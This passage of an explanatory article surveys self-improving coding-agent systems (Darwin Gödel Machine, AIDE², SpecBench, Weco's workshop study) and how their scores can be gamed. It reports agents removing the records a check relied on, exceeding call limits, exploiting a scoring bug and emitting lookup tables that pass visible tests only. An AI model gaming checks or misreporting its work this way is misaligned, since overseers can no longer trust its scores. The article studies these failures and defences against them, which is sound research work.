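Here I_t is the improver after t rounds, L is the language model, which never changes, and û scores an improver by the average quality of the solutions it produces.

With GPT-4, the average score on a puzzle about finding a hidden rule in noisy bit strings rose over the first three rounds. One improver developed on this puzzle also did better on five other tasks. On 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, it scored 75.1%, against 21.2% for the original improver. With the weaker GPT-3.5, average performance fell, and only 12% of runs gained at least 3%.

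A bug in the scoring function let some solutions reach an "accuracy" of over 1,000%. The function counted matches between predictions and answers, but a program could return its predictions in an array of the wrong shape. If 100 predictions form a column and the 100 answers form a row, Python's NumPy library compares every prediction with every answer. If half of the 10,000 comparisons match, dividing by 100 gives an accuracy of 5,000%.

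A second problem concerned the limits on how often a program could call the language model. When Zelikman and colleagues didn't strictly enforce these limits, most programs stayed within them at first. Programs that exceeded the limits scored better, so the search favoured them.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The Darwin Gödel Machine also relies on test results, but it keeps many versions of the agent. It starts with one coding agent, a small Python program around a language model with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Each new agent comes from four steps:

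1. The system picks a parent from its archive of agents.
2. OpenAI's o1 model reads the logs of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent edits a copy of its own code to add the improvement.
4. The system tests the new agent on coding tasks. It adds the agent to the archive if the agent runs and can still edit code, even if the score is lower than the parent's.

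Parents with high scores and few working children are more likely to be picked. If an agent solves a share α of the tasks and has n such children, its weight is

w = 1/(1 + exp(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

and its chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. Suppose the archive holds three agents:

| Tasks solved | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
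| 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 35% |
| 40% | 1 | 0.134 | 48% |
| 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 17% |

The second agent is the most likely to be chosen as a parent, although the first has a higher score. A weak agent also has some chance of being chosen, which matters because a change that lowers the score can make a later improvement possible. The line of agents that led to the best result on SWE-bench included two such drops in score.

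In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent can change its own prompts, tools and way of working. In one case, it replaced a tool that overwrote whole files with one that replaces a chosen piece of text. Later versions made several attempts at each task and used a language model to choose the best. The model's weights, the benchmark, and the search's rules for the archive and for choosing parents stay fixed.

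### Gains and costs

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of real problems from open-source Python projects, and Polyglot has exercises in several programming languages. On SWE-bench, the original agent solved 20.0% of the tasks and the best later one solved 50.0%. On Polyglot, the figures were 14.2% and 30.7%. They also tested versions with parts removed:

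| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot | Approximate cost on SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 50.0% | 38.0% | $22,000 |
| Original agent makes every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% | $10,000 |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% | $10,000 |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% | – |

The Polyglot figures in the table are for the 50 tasks that guided the search. On the full benchmark, the best agent scored 30.7%, compared with 38.0% on those 50, so about a third of the apparent gain was specific to those tasks.

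The archive seems essential, since almost all the improvement disappeared without it. The evidence for self-modification is weaker, because 19 of the 30 points of improvement on SWE-bench remained when the original agent wrote every new version. The complete system also cost more than twice as much, so the comparison doesn't show what the cheaper version could have achieved with the same budget. Zhang and colleagues repeated the complete system three times on Polyglot (mean 40.7%, standard deviation 2.3 points) but report no repeats for SWE-bench.

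Some of the gains carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent developed on SWE-bench solved 59.5% of tasks, compared with 19.0% for the original. The agent developed on Polyglot with o3-mini gained only about one point when Zhang and colleagues switched it to either of two Claude models.

### No reference program for a better agent

An evaluator can compare every output of a kernel with PyTorch's, but no reference program defines the right behaviour for a coding agent. Requiring the agent to behave exactly like its previous version would rule out any improvement. It has to be judged by a benchmark score instead of a specification, and the score covers only the chosen tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine also relies on the assumption that an agent that gets better at coding tasks gets better at modifying itself.

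The score is also noisy. If an agent solves 40% of tasks of a certain kind, its score on a random sample of 60 will often be 6 points too high or too low. A search that tests dozens of agents and keeps the highest scorer will tend to pick one whose score is too high by chance.

Zhang and colleagues describe a run in which the score rose without the intended improvement. The goal was to stop the model from inventing accounts of using a tool, such as a test suite it had never run. One agent got a perfect score after only two modifications. Against its instructions, it had removed records that the check relied on, so the problem remained but was no longer detected. Another agent made real progress but scored only 1.67 out of 2. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agents, and such cheating was more frequent when the code was visible.

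Later versions can inherit this kind of mistake. In Sakana's kernel search, a false speedup could spread because later prompts used the kernel as an example. An accepted agent has more influence than a kernel because it also writes the next version. If its score is inflated, correctly scored versions may fail to match it. The archive offers some protection because it keeps other branches available, but a falsely high score makes the faulty agent a likely parent.

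### How far visible and withheld scores diverge

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a study by Weco AI for a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, measured how often a rising score is misleading. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, reprint it alongside newer experiments. The study used two kinds of task:

- **Kernels.** On 43 KernelBench tasks, the agent saw how fast its kernel ran on its own. The withheld test put the kernel into the training of a complete model and measured the training speed.
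- **Algorithms.** On 10 problems from ALE-Bench, which covers tasks such as scheduling and packing, the agent saw its score on a few test cases. The withheld test used the full set.

The study counted a result as reward hacking if the visible score improved and the withheld score didn't. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 each made 100 revisions per attempt, with three attempts per task. In one configuration, the model only searched for a better score. In the other four, it also sometimes reviewed its earlier changes for signs of cheating, and any warning went into its later prompts.

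| When the model reviewed its work | Hacking on kernels | Hacking on algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps, at random | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| Whenever the visible score reached a new best | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Across all configurations, the rates were 73.8% for kernels and 46.8% for algorithms. Reviewing had no consistent benefit. It is hard to see why reviewing 15% of steps would help with kernels when reviewing 10% or 20% doesn't, so chance may explain part of the pattern. The models also ranked differently on the two kinds of task. Without reviews, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate on kernels (84.0%) and the lowest on algorithms (33.3%).

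The problem grew with the number of revisions. On kernels, the share of tasks with a visible gain exceeded the share with a real gain by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 after 100. Early revisions apparently produced most of the real improvements, while later ones increasingly raised only the visible score.

The study's definition of hacking includes failures that involve no cheating. If a kernel takes only 2% of training time, for example, timing noise could hide the effect of even a large speedup. The agents revised kernels and algorithms, not their own code, so the results are only indirect evidence about the Darwin Gödel Machine.

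*SpecBench* gives a clearer case of a search selecting the wrong program. Its tasks have visible tests for single features and withheld tests that combine them. Asked to write a C compiler, OpenAI's Codex wrote a real one that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the withheld ones. Later in the same run, it produced a 2,900-line table of stored answers that passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the withheld ones. The search selected the table because it ranked programs by the visible tests.

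Adding more visible tests didn't reliably narrow the gap between visible and withheld scores. Visible tests that combined features cut the gap from 35 to 9 points for a database task, but for the C compiler it grew by 25 points.

### Withheld tests inside the loop

One approach is to show the agent one score and select agents by another. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) describes AIDE², a Weco AI system that does this. An inner agent improves programs using a visible score and a fixed dollar budget. An outer agent rewrites the inner agent's code, and a fixed rule keeps the rewrite only if the programs the new inner agent produces do better on withheld data.

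In an eight-day run, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the system accepted seven. The withheld grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites. Among other changes, the final agent reads a short summary of earlier attempts instead of the full history. This made its typical prompts 7 to 50 times shorter on the tests, which can allow more attempts within a fixed budget.

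The outer agent saw the withheld grades of earlier versions, so by the end those grades were not entirely new evidence. Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested the agents on four other benchmarks, where the final agent matched or beat the human-designed one. They also repeated the workshop study's kernel test on 38 combinations of a kernel and a training program. The hacking rate fell from 55% to 32%, compared with 39% for the human-designed agent.

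These results support withheld grading, but they come from the company that makes AIDE, and the kernel sample is small. The drop from 55% to 32% amounts to about nine combinations. Srikanth and colleagues don't know which rewrites caused the drop, and they didn't run a version that selected agents by the visible score, so the drop can't be attributed to withheld grading alone.

One task's scoring program crashed on every test case if a single case failed, and the final agent's code included a patch that prevented this. Although the patch seems legitimate, it means that the agent's rewrites could also affect how the system graded it.

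In the main run, the human-designed agent made all the rewrites, so the improved agents never modified themselves. Srikanth and colleagues separately tested whether an improved agent was better at rewriting. Over three runs each, the average final grades were 0.780 with the improved agent and 0.782 with the human-designed one. They call the result inconclusive. They also warn that one lucky grade can make a false improvement the starting point for every later rewrite.

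### Changing the search and the evaluator

Other successors change parts that the Darwin Gödel Machine left fixed. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by how well its descendants perform, since an agent that codes well may not produce descendants that do. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a theorem that, under certain assumptions, knowing this measure's true value would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. A real system has to estimate the value from test results, which can have the same flaws as before.

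Live-SWE-agent changes its own tools while working on a task, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). *Hyperagents* (2026) keeps the archive but combines the agent that does tasks and the agent that writes modifications into a single editable program. The program can therefore also change how it improves itself, and a bad change to that process could affect every later modification on that branch.

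*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) goes furthest by letting the evaluators evolve alongside the agents. It argues that a fixed evaluator is a weakness because agents can exhaust a benchmark or learn to exploit it. *SpecBench* illustrates how a fixed set of tests can permanently miss a type of error. A compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision passed a standard suite of over 900 programs but accepted many invalid programs, which the suite did not test for.

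An evaluator that agents can change could also become more lenient. The Red Queen Gödel Machine accepts a new evaluator only if it passes a check against known correct answers, which the evaluators can't alter. Any kind of error those answers don't cover could still pass from one generation to the next.
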